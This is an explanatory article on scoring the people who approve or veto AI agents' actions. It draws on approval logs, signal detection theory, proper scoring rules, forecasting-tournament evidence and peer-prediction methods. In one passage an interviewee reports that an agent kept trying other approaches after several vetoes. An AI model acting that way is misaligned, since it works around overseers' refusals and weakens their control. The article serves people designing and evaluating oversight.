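# Scoring the people who approve or veto AI actions

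## What a log of approvals and vetoes shows, and what it leaves out

In human approval of AI actions, an AI system stops before doing something risky and waits for a person, the overseer, to allow or forbid it. This is common with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many systems keep an approval log, which records each request, the overseer's decision, its time and sometimes a reason. Such a log seems to provide the data for scoring how well each overseer separates dangerous requests from safe ones. A request is dangerous if the action would do serious harm if the agent carried it out.

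Organisations want that number to help them choose overseers, train them and decide how far to rely on them. They may also have to prove that their oversight is real. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defined "meaningful" oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. The same document defines "effective" oversight as having a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Under both definitions, an organisation has to show that decisions came out better with the overseer than they would have without one. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of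 effective control. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says an auditor should look at how often reviewers reject or correct the system's outputs, their reasons, their training and the time they spend. It adds that a high correction rate is not good oversight in itself.

### The request and the record

In *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends that developers sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, takes medium-risk ones while keeping an operator informed, and waits for explicit approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. An approval request should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions so far. AWS also advises automatically filtering out clear policy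 violations first, so the mix of requests an overseer sees depends partly on the filter.

The overseer may be a developer deciding whether a coding agent can run a command. Claims reviewers do related work. In WISeR, a Medicare programme in which technology companies screen requests for cover, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) require a licensed clinician to review every refusal. The refusal is the risky action there, so a clinician who overturns one is in effect vetoing it. The companies have 72 hours to answer requests submitted through their electronic portals, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Social media moderators have only seconds to judge a post that software has flagged, EDPS notes.

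Anthropic documents each field in the log of its coding agent, Claude Code. Each permission decision produces an event with a timestamp, the name of the tool the agent wanted to use, an identifier for that use, the word "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. The source matters because an "accept" need not come from a person. The value "config" means that a setting or a saved rule made the decision without a prompt. If a developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again", the interactive version logs one human approval, and later calls that match the new rule appear as "config". A "reject" can be a deliberate "No" or a prompt that the developer dismissed without answering, and only the source field distinguishes them. The event includes the text of a command only if someone has turned on a setting for it. It has no field for the overseer's reason, although AWS advises logging a rationale,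 the reviewer's identity and the time with every decision.

Some records allow a response between approval and veto. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a format for recording work that people and agents share, lets a reviewer approve a modified version of what the agent produced. A flag marks whether the reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it. Anyone scoring overseers would have to treat a replacement much like a veto and a refinement much like an approval.

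A logged approval or veto can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt had told the user too little. The prompts showed commands but not what the commands would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A wrong approval given on so little information is weak evidence about the person who gave it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than a preference. Vetoes can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent carry on with another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. In such a case, the log would show a veto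 whether or not it prevented anything.

### Four results of a decision

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for yes-or-no judgments on noisy evidence, classifies each decision by what the case was and what the person decided. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. The table below applies it to approvals by two imaginary overseers, A and B. Each answers 10,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. A approves every request, while B vetoes 12 dangerous requests and 300 safe ones.

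| | Overseer vetoes | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | Hit (A: 0, B: 12) | Miss (A: 20, B: 8) |
| Safe request | False alarm (A: 0, B: 300) | Correct approval (A: 9,980, B: 9,680) |

The hit rate, the share of dangerous requests that an overseer vetoes, is 0% for A and 60% for B. The false-alarm rate, the share of safe requests that an overseer vetoes, is 0% for A and about 3% for B. The base rate, the share of all requests that are dangerous, is 0.2% for both.

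A has decided correctly 99.8% of the time and B 96.9%, so A scores higher on percent correct, but a script that always pressed "yes" would have matched A's score. Percent correct is flawed because it gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. EDPS contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a clinic that fails to detect a breast cancer, which may lead to a death. Suppose a miss does 50 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. A's 20 misses then do 1,000 units of harm, while B's 8 misses do 400 and its 300 false alarms do 300, for a total of 700.

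The ranking depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. B avoided 12 misses but added 300 false alarms, so B ranks higher only if a miss is more than 25 times as bad. Someone has to choose that ratio, and the people harmed by misses may disagree about it with the people harmed by false alarms. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes this point about lending, where a bad loan hurts the lender and a wrongly refused one hurts the applicant. With agents, false alarms mostly delay the people waiting for the work, while a miss can harm strangers.

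Counting only correct vetoes would be no better, since an overseer who vetoed everything would get full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, and recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors.

### Skill and threshold

An overseer's hit rate depends on their skill, which is how well they tell dangerous requests from safe ones, and their threshold, which is how much suspicion they need before vetoing. An overseer who becomes more nervous after a bad week will veto more dangerous requests and more safe ones, with no gain in skill.

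The simplest model separates the two as follows. Every request arouses some degree of suspicion. For safe requests the suspicion varies along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and for dangerous requests it varies along a curve of the same width, further up the scale. The overseer vetoes whatever passes a fixed point. Skill, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

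d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The threshold, written c, is the distance of the fixed point from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher c means more reluctance to veto. For B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.03) is −1.88, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.8.

The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* shows how percent correct can differ between equally skilled people. Two people take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. They average 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a d′ of 2 and differ only in how readily they say "old". The encyclopedia also describes a test with only old faces, on which a person who answers "old"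 every time may have a perfect memory or none at all.

A's record has the same defect. Both rates are zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ is undefined. A common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution* also describes, adds one half to each count and one to each total. A's hit rate then becomes 0.5/21 and the false-alarm rate 0.5/9,981, which makes d′ about 1.9. That is almost B's figure, even though A never vetoed anything, and it arises only because there were 20 cases of one kind and 9,980 of the other. A may have excellent judgment but be extremely reluctant to act on it, or may not be reading the requests.

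Costs and the base rate together determine where the threshold ought to be. If correct decisions cost nothing, the cheapest rule is to veto when the evidence is more likely under danger than under safety by at least this factor:

(share of safe requests ÷ share of dangerous requests) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With the figures above, that is 499 × 1/50, or about 10. This means a veto is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, about 2%. In the model, B vetoes slightly too readily, at a factor of nearly 6. With the same skill and the best threshold, B would stop about 10 dangerous requests and 160 safe ones, at an expected loss of roughly 665 instead of 700. The exact figures depend on the assumption of two normal curves of equal width, and one pair of rates is not enough to test it.

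An employer would respond to a badly placed threshold with clearer instructions about how serious each kind of error is. Poor skill may call for training, but the cause can also lie outside the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, includes among its preconditions that the relevant cues be accessible, observable and timely. B's d′ therefore measures B's performance with a particular prompt and queue. Separating skill from threshold is also useful when the overseer is a language model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests whether a long, rigorous-looking account of the work makes such overseers worse at spotting errors (a lower d′) or more inclined to reject whatever they see (a lower c).

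An agreement rate cannot replace either measure. EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS uses this figure to question whether the officers were really judging for themselves. The question is fair, but B agrees with the agent 96.9% of the time and still stops most of the dangerous requests. Whether 95% is too high depends on how often Viogén is wrong and whether the officers disagree with it in the right cases.

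### Rare harm, late harm and missing outcomes

So far we have assumed that someone knows which 20 requests were dangerous. In practice, the scorer has only the log and any known incidents.

Dangerous requests are rare. An overseer who answers 50 requests a day needs 200 working days to get through 10,000, and meets a dangerous one about every ten days. After 1,000 requests, B would have seen roughly two. A person whose true hit rate is 60% catches both 36% of the time and neither 16% of the time. Even the full record, 12 out of 20, is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%. That range doesn't account for the score's reliability, which is how far it would repeat on another occasion. Rarity may also change the overseer, because vigilance declines when obvious failures hardly ever turn up, as EDPS notes.

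Harm can also surface late. If a command leaks a password that nobody exploits for a year, the approval counts as a good one until then. If only half of A's 20 harms have come to light by the time A is scored, A appears to have let through 10. The log does little to reveal the rest. Claude Code's log links each approved action to a result, but that result covers things like whether the tool succeeded, how long it took and what error it produced, so the log records a command that deletes the wrong folder without an error message as a success.

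A vetoed action has no outcome. According to Anthropic's documentation, rejected calls don't produce a tool result. Statisticians call the general problem selective labels, where outcomes are seen only for cases decided one way. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where the main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour encountered the same problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. The company had repayment data for every loan its officers approved but none for the applications they refused.

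The overseer picked the cases that have outcomes, so they are not a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers who tested credit-scoring algorithms on approved applicants systematically misjudged the algorithms' accuracy for applicants as a whole. It also explains that more data of the same kind would not help, because nobody can recover counterfactual outcomes without further assumptions. An example of such an outcome is what would have happened if a particular detained defendant had been released.

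The logs don't record which requests were dangerous. On the generous assumption that every harm has surfaced and been traced to the right approval, A's log contains 10,000 approvals and 20 incidents, and B's contains 9,688 approvals, 8 incidents and 312 vetoes of unknown merit. B's lower incident count alone doesn't show better oversight, because an overseer who vetoed 60% of the same queue at random would also expect 8 incidents, along with nearly 6,000 false alarms.

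B's hit rate could be anything from 0%, if all 312 vetoes stopped safe requests, to 97.5%, if all of them stopped dangerous ones. B's total cost must be between 400 and 712, which is below A's 1,000. That still does not show that B did any good, because B may have had an easier queue. If every veto was a false alarm, B's queue held only 8 dangerous requests, and approving everything would have cost 400 instead of 712. At a cost ratio of 50 to 1, B improved on approving everything, which is the comparison in the EDPS definition, only if at least 7 of the 312 vetoed requests were dangerous. The example stipulates that 12 were, but a real log does not include that number.

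## Scoring an overseer's stated probabilities of harm

An approval shows only that the overseer's suspicion stayed below their threshold for a veto. Someone who sees a 0.1% chance of harm and someone who sees a 10% chance may both approve, and their decisions will look the same in the log. An organisation could learn more by having overseers enter, with every decision, the probability that the action would do serious harm if carried out. At the earlier cost ratio of 50 to 1, a veto is worthwhile above about 2%, so approving at a stated 10% would reveal a badly placed threshold. Approving a dangerous request at a stated 0.1% would suggest poor judgment or bad luck, and the organisation would need a long record to distinguish the two.

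The formulas for scoring these probabilities require knowing whether each request was dangerous. This is often unknown for vetoed requests and for requests whose harm surfaces late, but the scores have other problems even when every outcome is known.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability, q, and the outcome, x, which is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a safe one:

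Brier score = (q − x)²

An overseer who states a 10% probability of harm scores 0.01 if the request was safe and 0.81 if it was dangerous. Lower scores are better, and the average over many requests lies between 0 and 1. Some researchers add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score on yes-or-no questions.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A stated 10% probability of harm scores 0.11 if the request was safe and 2.30 if it was dangerous.

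Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report their true probability. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose an overseer believes that the chance of harm is p but states q. The expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the overseer states. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the overseer gets the lowest expected score by being honest. If the score were the distance between q and x without squaring, its expected value would be p + q(1 − 2p), and the overseer would do best by stating 0% whenever they believed the chance of harm was below 50%, as they would for nearly every request to approve an agent's action.

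The proof covers only people who want a good average score. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring based on football prediction tournaments at the University of York, MacKay (2025) points out that the proof no longer applies if there is a bonus for passing a fixed score, and that any reward has to be proportional to the score. Winner-takes-all prizes cause the same problem, because players just behind the leader do better by gambling. When MacKay was leading the 2010 tournament with a few games to go, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated.

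### Calibration error and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts. The first step is to group together all requests that received the same stated probability. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

N is the number of requests, nₖ the number in group k, fₖ the probability stated for that group, oₖ the share of the group that was dangerous, and o the base rate. The first part is calibration error, the gap between what the overseer stated and what happened. The second is resolution, which measures how much the share of dangerous requests varies between groups. Higher resolution lowers the score. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the queue's base rate. The table works through the calculation for ten imaginary forecasts.

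| Stated probability | Outcomes (1 = dangerous) | Observed share | Squared errors | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0.04 | 4 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.04 | 4 × (0 − 0.30)² = 0.36 |
| 50% | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 4 × (0.50 − 0.25)² = 0.25 | 4 × (0.25 − 0.30)² = 0.01 |
| 90% | 1, 1 | 100% | 0.02 | 2 × (0.90 − 1)² = 0.02 | 2 × (1 − 0.30)² = 0.98 |
| Total ÷ 10 | | 30% | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.135 |

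Uncertainty is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.210, and 0.031 − 0.135 + 0.210 gives 0.106, the same as the average squared error.

Most of this overseer's calibration error comes from the 50% group, where only one request in four was dangerous. Relabeling the three groups 0%, 25% and 100% would cut the score to 0.075 without making the overseer any better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones. With ten forecasts, this correction would mostly fit chance variation, but with many it works. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on forecasting bots, reports that a standard recalibration of their past forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Relabeling can't fix poor resolution, because safe and dangerous requests that the overseer gave the same number would still share a number afterward. Resolution is therefore the part of the score closest to skill, or d′.

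A calibration curve plots the observed share of dangerous requests in each group against the stated probability, so perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. Drawing the curve at low probabilities takes a lot of data. If an overseer correctly states a 1% probability for each of 100 requests, there is a 37% chance that none of them is dangerous. If the true rate is 2%, twice what the overseer stated, that chance is still 13%.

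### When nearly every request is safe

Suppose overseer B from the earlier example had also stated perfectly calibrated probabilities, 3.8% for each of the 312 vetoed requests (12 of them dangerous) and 0.08% for each of the 9,688 approved ones (8 of them dangerous). The next table compares B with two people who never read the requests, one who always states 0% and one who always states the base rate, 0.2%.

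| | Always 0% | Always 0.2% | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.002000 | 0.001996 | 0.001953 |
| Average logarithmic score | Infinite | 0.0144 | 0.0116 |
| Total cost if the organisation vetoes above 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |

An overseer who always states 0% has a squared error of 1 on each of the 20 dangerous requests and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.0020. B, who stopped 60% of the dangerous requests, scores only about 2% better than someone who always states the base rate. The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so raising the stated probability of a dangerous request from 0.2% to 3.8% reduces the squared error only from 0.996 to 0.925.

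B's lead could also be luck. MacKay gives a formula for how much the difference between two forecasters' average Brier scores varies by chance. For B and the base-rate forecaster, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.000025, so B's lead of 0.000043 is 1.7 standard deviations. Even after 10,000 requests, that is less than the two standard deviations MacKay treats as convincing.

The logarithmic score works better here because it depends on ratios, and 3.8% is 19 times the base rate. On this score, B does about 20% better than the base-rate forecaster, a lead of 2.7 standard deviations. But the penalty has no limit. If an overseer states 0% for one dangerous request, their average penalty is permanently infinite, whatever they stated for the other 9,999. Even stating one in a million for a dangerous request brings a penalty of 13.8 points, against 6.2 for stating the base rate. An organisation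 can set a minimum probability above zero, but the ranking of overseers may then depend on the minimum it chooses.

### Adjusting for the queue and for cost

Raw scores cannot fairly compare overseers with different queues. If 2% of requests were dangerous instead of 0.2%, someone who always stated the base rate would score 0.0196, about ten times worse, with no change in ability. A skill score corrects for this by measuring improvement on a baseline:

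skill score = 1 − (overseer's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

B's is about 0.02, and anyone who only knows the base rate gets 0. MacKay warns that the division also rescales the differences due to skill, and he sees no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different frequencies. Dividing can also make the rule improper when the baseline's score depends on the same outcomes. Subtracting the baseline's score keeps the rule proper, because nothing the overseer states can change that score.

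Requests in the same queue also differ in difficulty. Forecasting researchers usually adjust for this by comparing people on the same question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the common method, which subtracts the question's average score from each person's score and divides by the standard deviation. They also describe item response models, which come from educational testing and estimate each person's skill, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates good forecasters from poor ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts other people made just before it. All these methods need several people to answer the same question. In most approval systems one overseer answers each request, so an organisation would have to send some requests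 to several people.

An organisation can weight each request by its stakes and keep the scoring rule proper if it fixes the weight beforehand and applies it whether or not the action proves harmful. Multiplying the squared error by 50 only when the action proves harmful makes the rule improper. If an overseer believes the chance of harm is p and states q, the expected score becomes 50p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = 50p/(49p + 1). An overseer who believed the chance of harm was 2% would do best by stating about 50%.

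Another proper method penalizes the overseer for wrong decisions implied by the stated probabilities. With a veto threshold of about 2%, the penalty is 50 for a dangerous request rated below the threshold and 1 for a safe request rated above it. The last row of the table uses this method, and B does 30% better there than the other two. The method scores a stated 5% and a stated 90% the same, since both imply a veto. A weighted sum of such penalties over many thresholds can distinguish them. The Brier score is a sum of this kind that gives every threshold from 0% to 100% equal weight, so almost all of its weight lies well above the range where an overseer facing rare harm has to make distinctions. Moving weight towards 2% makes B's advantage larger but hardly more certain. The 30% lead is still about 1.7 standard deviations from zero, because it depends on the same 12 dangerous requests.

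For rare disasters such as earthquakes, MacKay describes an asymmetric proper reward. A forecaster who states probability q always receives 1 − q, plus the natural logarithm of q, which is negative, if the event happens. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the first part from almost 1 to 0.9, but if an earthquake happens, the forecaster loses a further 2.3 instead of 13.8.

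### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that such scores can identify skilled people comes from geopolitics. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments between university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won each year. Over four years it collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 events from thousands of volunteers (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

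*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which began with 2,246 participants and covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until the end. The project was also an experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. Those who were trained learned to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

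Trained forecasters were more accurate in both years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that, over the full four years, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. Both calibration and resolution improved in the first two years. Volunteers were well calibrated overall but overconfident at the top of the scale. Forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open came true only about 70% of the time.

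After the first year the project put its 60 best performers, the top 2%, into elite teams of "superforecasters". *Psychological Strategies* reports that they beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. If their first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, citing Tetlock's book on the project, gives a correlation of 0.65 between all forecasters' performance in one year and the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year.

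The superforecasters' record does not isolate individual skill, because the project gave them talented teammates when it selected them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) provides a cleaner test because it left out the elite teams. The researchers studied 743 people who had taken part in both years, and standardised scores within each question because volunteers chose which ones to answer. After the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered 15 of them on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. The two groups' scores stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the next 174 questions. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently different questions rank the same people, was 0.88 out of 1.

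That is high reliability for a score of human judgment, but some of it may reflect the person's circumstances. Forecasters in teams were more accurate, and volunteers stayed in the same experimental condition in the second year if that condition continued. Effort also mattered, and superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But constant revision cannot explain the whole gap in accuracy, because superforecasters already had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the first week of a question, compared with averages of 0.38 to 0.46 for the other groups, on the doubled scale that runs to 2.

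Mellers and colleagues (2019) report that, in the project's data, rounding the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. A scale in steps of 10% would be useless to an overseer, since the decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 2%. An approval form would need choices such as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

### Forecasting tournaments in 2025 and 2026

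Recent tournaments have shown that it can take hundreds of questions to separate forecasters of similar ability. MacKay considers a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 percentage points off on questions that are truly 50–50. Over 100 questions, that forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities, and over 400 the chance falls to 2%. In 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same language model with different search tools. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, the differences between their scores could be noise, even with 327 questions to compare them on. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, used 1,417 questions and could detect differences of 0.004 in the Brier score. B's lead over the base-rate forecaster is about a hundredth of that, although scores on rare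 events also vary less by chance.

Testing people directly may be quicker than waiting for them to build a track record. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025) presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The test includes real forecasting questions and tasks on probability. Sensitivity to base rates predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, and this sensitivity matters when only one request in 500 is dangerous. A newsletter post with the same title, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, reports that an earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. That could be enough for an organisation that mainly wants to avoid appointing poor overseers. The test would still have to predict how well people judge commands and file changes, which require different knowledge from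 world politics.

Subject knowledge may count for as much as a general forecasting record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though with so few questions it could have missed a modest difference. The institute hopes to use questions that resolve by 2030 to learn how accuracy over short periods relates to accuracy over five to eight years, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* It is similarly uncertain whether an overseer who accurately predicts harms that appear within days would be as accurate about harms that take years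 to appear.

A dispute about AI forecasters raises a problem with baselines, because a forecaster can score well by copying good odds. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price when they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters' scores with those of the prices they had seen. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus had allowed for the number of comparisons. MacKay found a similar case in 2010, when the runner-up in a contest had submitted the bookmakers' probabilities throughout and finished 0.002 behind the winner.

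Overseers may also see a risk estimate that the system attaches to each approval request. An overseer who copied that estimate would be as accurate as the system but would add nothing. A test of whether oversight improves decisions, as the EDPS definition requires, therefore has to use the estimate the overseer saw as the baseline, instead of the base rate.

### From forecasters to overseers

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers had months to research a question, discuss it and change their minds. An overseer may have a minute, and a revised probability comes too late once the agent has acted. The forecasting record supports the idea that people differ reliably in judging uncertain events, but it is weaker evidence of who would judge well quickly. Stating a number also takes time, and an overseer who has already decided to approve may enter one that fits the decision. Asking for the probability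 before the decision would make this less likely, and asking only on a random sample of requests would take less of the overseer's time.

Volunteers could also pick their questions. On average they answered 48 of the 85 questions that closed in the first year and 65 of the 114 that closed in the second. Overseers have to answer whatever arrives, so they cannot improve their scores by skipping hard cases. Their queues may still differ in difficulty, for instance if experienced staff receive the riskiest requests.

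Tournaments and oversight differ even more in the number of informative cases. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise tournament organisers to pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months and then select the top 2% of forecasters. IARPA chose questions with uncertain answers. At a base rate of 0.2%, an overseer answering 50 requests a day would need about four years to see 100 dangerous ones.

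Forecasters in the project also received an updated Brier score whenever a question closed, and their forecasts did not determine whether the event took place. An overseer who states a high probability of harm, however, will usually veto the request, so no one observes whether it would have caused harm. A calibration curve drawn from the approval log would therefore have almost no data on the requests that worried the overseer most, those above the veto threshold.

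## Scoring judgments before the outcome is known

An organisation that learns of harm late, or never, can compare an overseer's judgment with other people's judgments of the same request. This works for vetoed requests as well as approved ones, because nobody has to carry out the action. The methods come mainly from work on product reviews and forecasting tournaments. They can all score an overseer wrongly when the other people are wrong.

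### Why a reward for agreement fails

The simplest scheme would give overseers a point whenever their decision matched a colleague's. Suppose two overseers both have B's hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 3%, make their mistakes independently, and review requests of which 0.2% are dangerous. If one of them finds a request suspicious, there is only about a 4% chance that it is dangerous and about a 5% chance that the colleague finds it suspicious too. The overseer would therefore earn the most points by approving every request, including the suspicious ones.

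Scoring overseers' judgments against the final decision would be no better. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an admissions committee member who can block any applicant and can therefore always match the outcome by voting no.

Their alternative, peer prediction, asks people only what they observed. The organisation uses each person's report to calculate how likely a colleague is to give each possible answer. When the colleague answers, it scores the first person by applying a proper scoring rule to those probabilities. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. The chance that the next rater will report a good experience is 54% after a bad experience and 71% after a good one. Under the logarithmic rule, a rater who has had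 a bad experience expects a penalty of 0.69 for saying so and 0.75 for lying. Rewarding agreement would favour the lie, since the next report is more likely to be good than bad.

The two overseers also score better by being honest, but only slightly. Reporting suspicion raises the calculated chance that the colleague is suspicious from 3% to 5%. An honest report then saves the suspicious overseer about 0.0065 points on average, roughly a tenth of the saving in the product example. Miller and colleagues show that an organisation can multiply all the scores until honesty and effort are worthwhile, but this multiplies the effect of luck too. Honesty is the best policy only for people who expect their colleagues to be honest, and the organisation has to know the base rate and the usual error rates to do the calculation.

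Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids the need for those rates by also asking each person what share of the others will give each answer. Each person then earns the logarithm of their answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. If 10% of overseers call a request dangerous when the group predicted 5%, each of them earns ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69. Those who called it safe earn ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.05. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

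The method works because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. Someone who finds a request suspicious has reason to expect more people to share that suspicion than the rest of the group expects, so "dangerous" should be a more common answer than predicted, even if only a minority gives it. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues found that the method made people more honest (*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, 2017), but an honest overseer can still have poor judgment.

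It also needs many respondents. In a group of five, one overseer calling a request dangerous is enough to give that answer a 20% share, far more than anyone would predict, so a false alarm would raise the overseer's score. Leaving out the overseer's own answer would instead penalize a lone dissenter without limit, because the dissenter's answer would have a share of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

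### Group estimates and noisy labels

Overseers who state probabilities give the organisation more to work with. In proxy scoring, a group's estimate of the probability, g, replaces the outcome in the Brier score:

Proxy score = (q − g)²

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) shows that this rule is proper if the group estimate, g, is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability, p, on average. The expected score is then (q − p)² plus the variance of g. The overseer's answer, q, doesn't affect the variance, so the best answer is p.

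For the group estimate, they use the mean forecast, m, pushed towards 0 or 1:

g = m² ÷ [m² + (1 − m)²]

This turns a mean of 80% into 94% and a mean of 2% into 0.04%. The adjustment makes sense when people hold separate pieces of evidence, since several weak reasons for the same conclusion add up to a strong one. Witkowski and colleagues explain that the mean needs no adjustment when everyone has the same evidence. Overseers who read the same approval prompt have nearly the same evidence, and turning their 2% into 0.04% would make a request that was close to being vetoed look safe.

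Surrogate scoring does not need an unbiased estimate. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start from a yes-or-no label with known error rates. The label misses a true harm with probability e₁ and reports a false one with probability e₀. If S(harm) and S(no harm) are the scores that the overseer would get under each true outcome, the corrected scores are:

If the label is "harm": [(1 − e₀) S(harm) − e₁ S(no harm)] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)

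If the label is "no harm": [(1 − e₁) S(no harm) − e₀ S(harm)] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose an overseer states a 10% probability of harm. Under the Brier score, S(harm) is then 0.81 and S(no harm) is 0.01. The label comes from a colleague with B's error rates, so e₁ is 0.40 and e₀ is 0.03. The corrected score is 1.371 if the label is "harm" and −0.032 if it is "no harm". The table shows that the labeling errors cancel out on average.

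| True state | Chance of label "harm" | Average corrected score | Brier score under the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60% | 0.60 × 1.371 − 0.40 × 0.032 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Safe | 3% | 0.03 × 1.371 − 0.97 × 0.032 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The correction removes the bias but adds noise. By the variance formula that Liu and colleagues derive, if an overseer always stated 10% and the base rate were 0.2%, the average corrected score would need about 47 times as many requests to be as precise as an average based on true outcomes. Small mistakes in the error rates also matter a great deal when harm is rare. If the colleague's false-alarm rate were really 3.2% instead of 3%, the corrected scores would imply that 0.55% of requests were dangerous, nearly three times the true figure. If it were 2.8%, the implied share would be negative.

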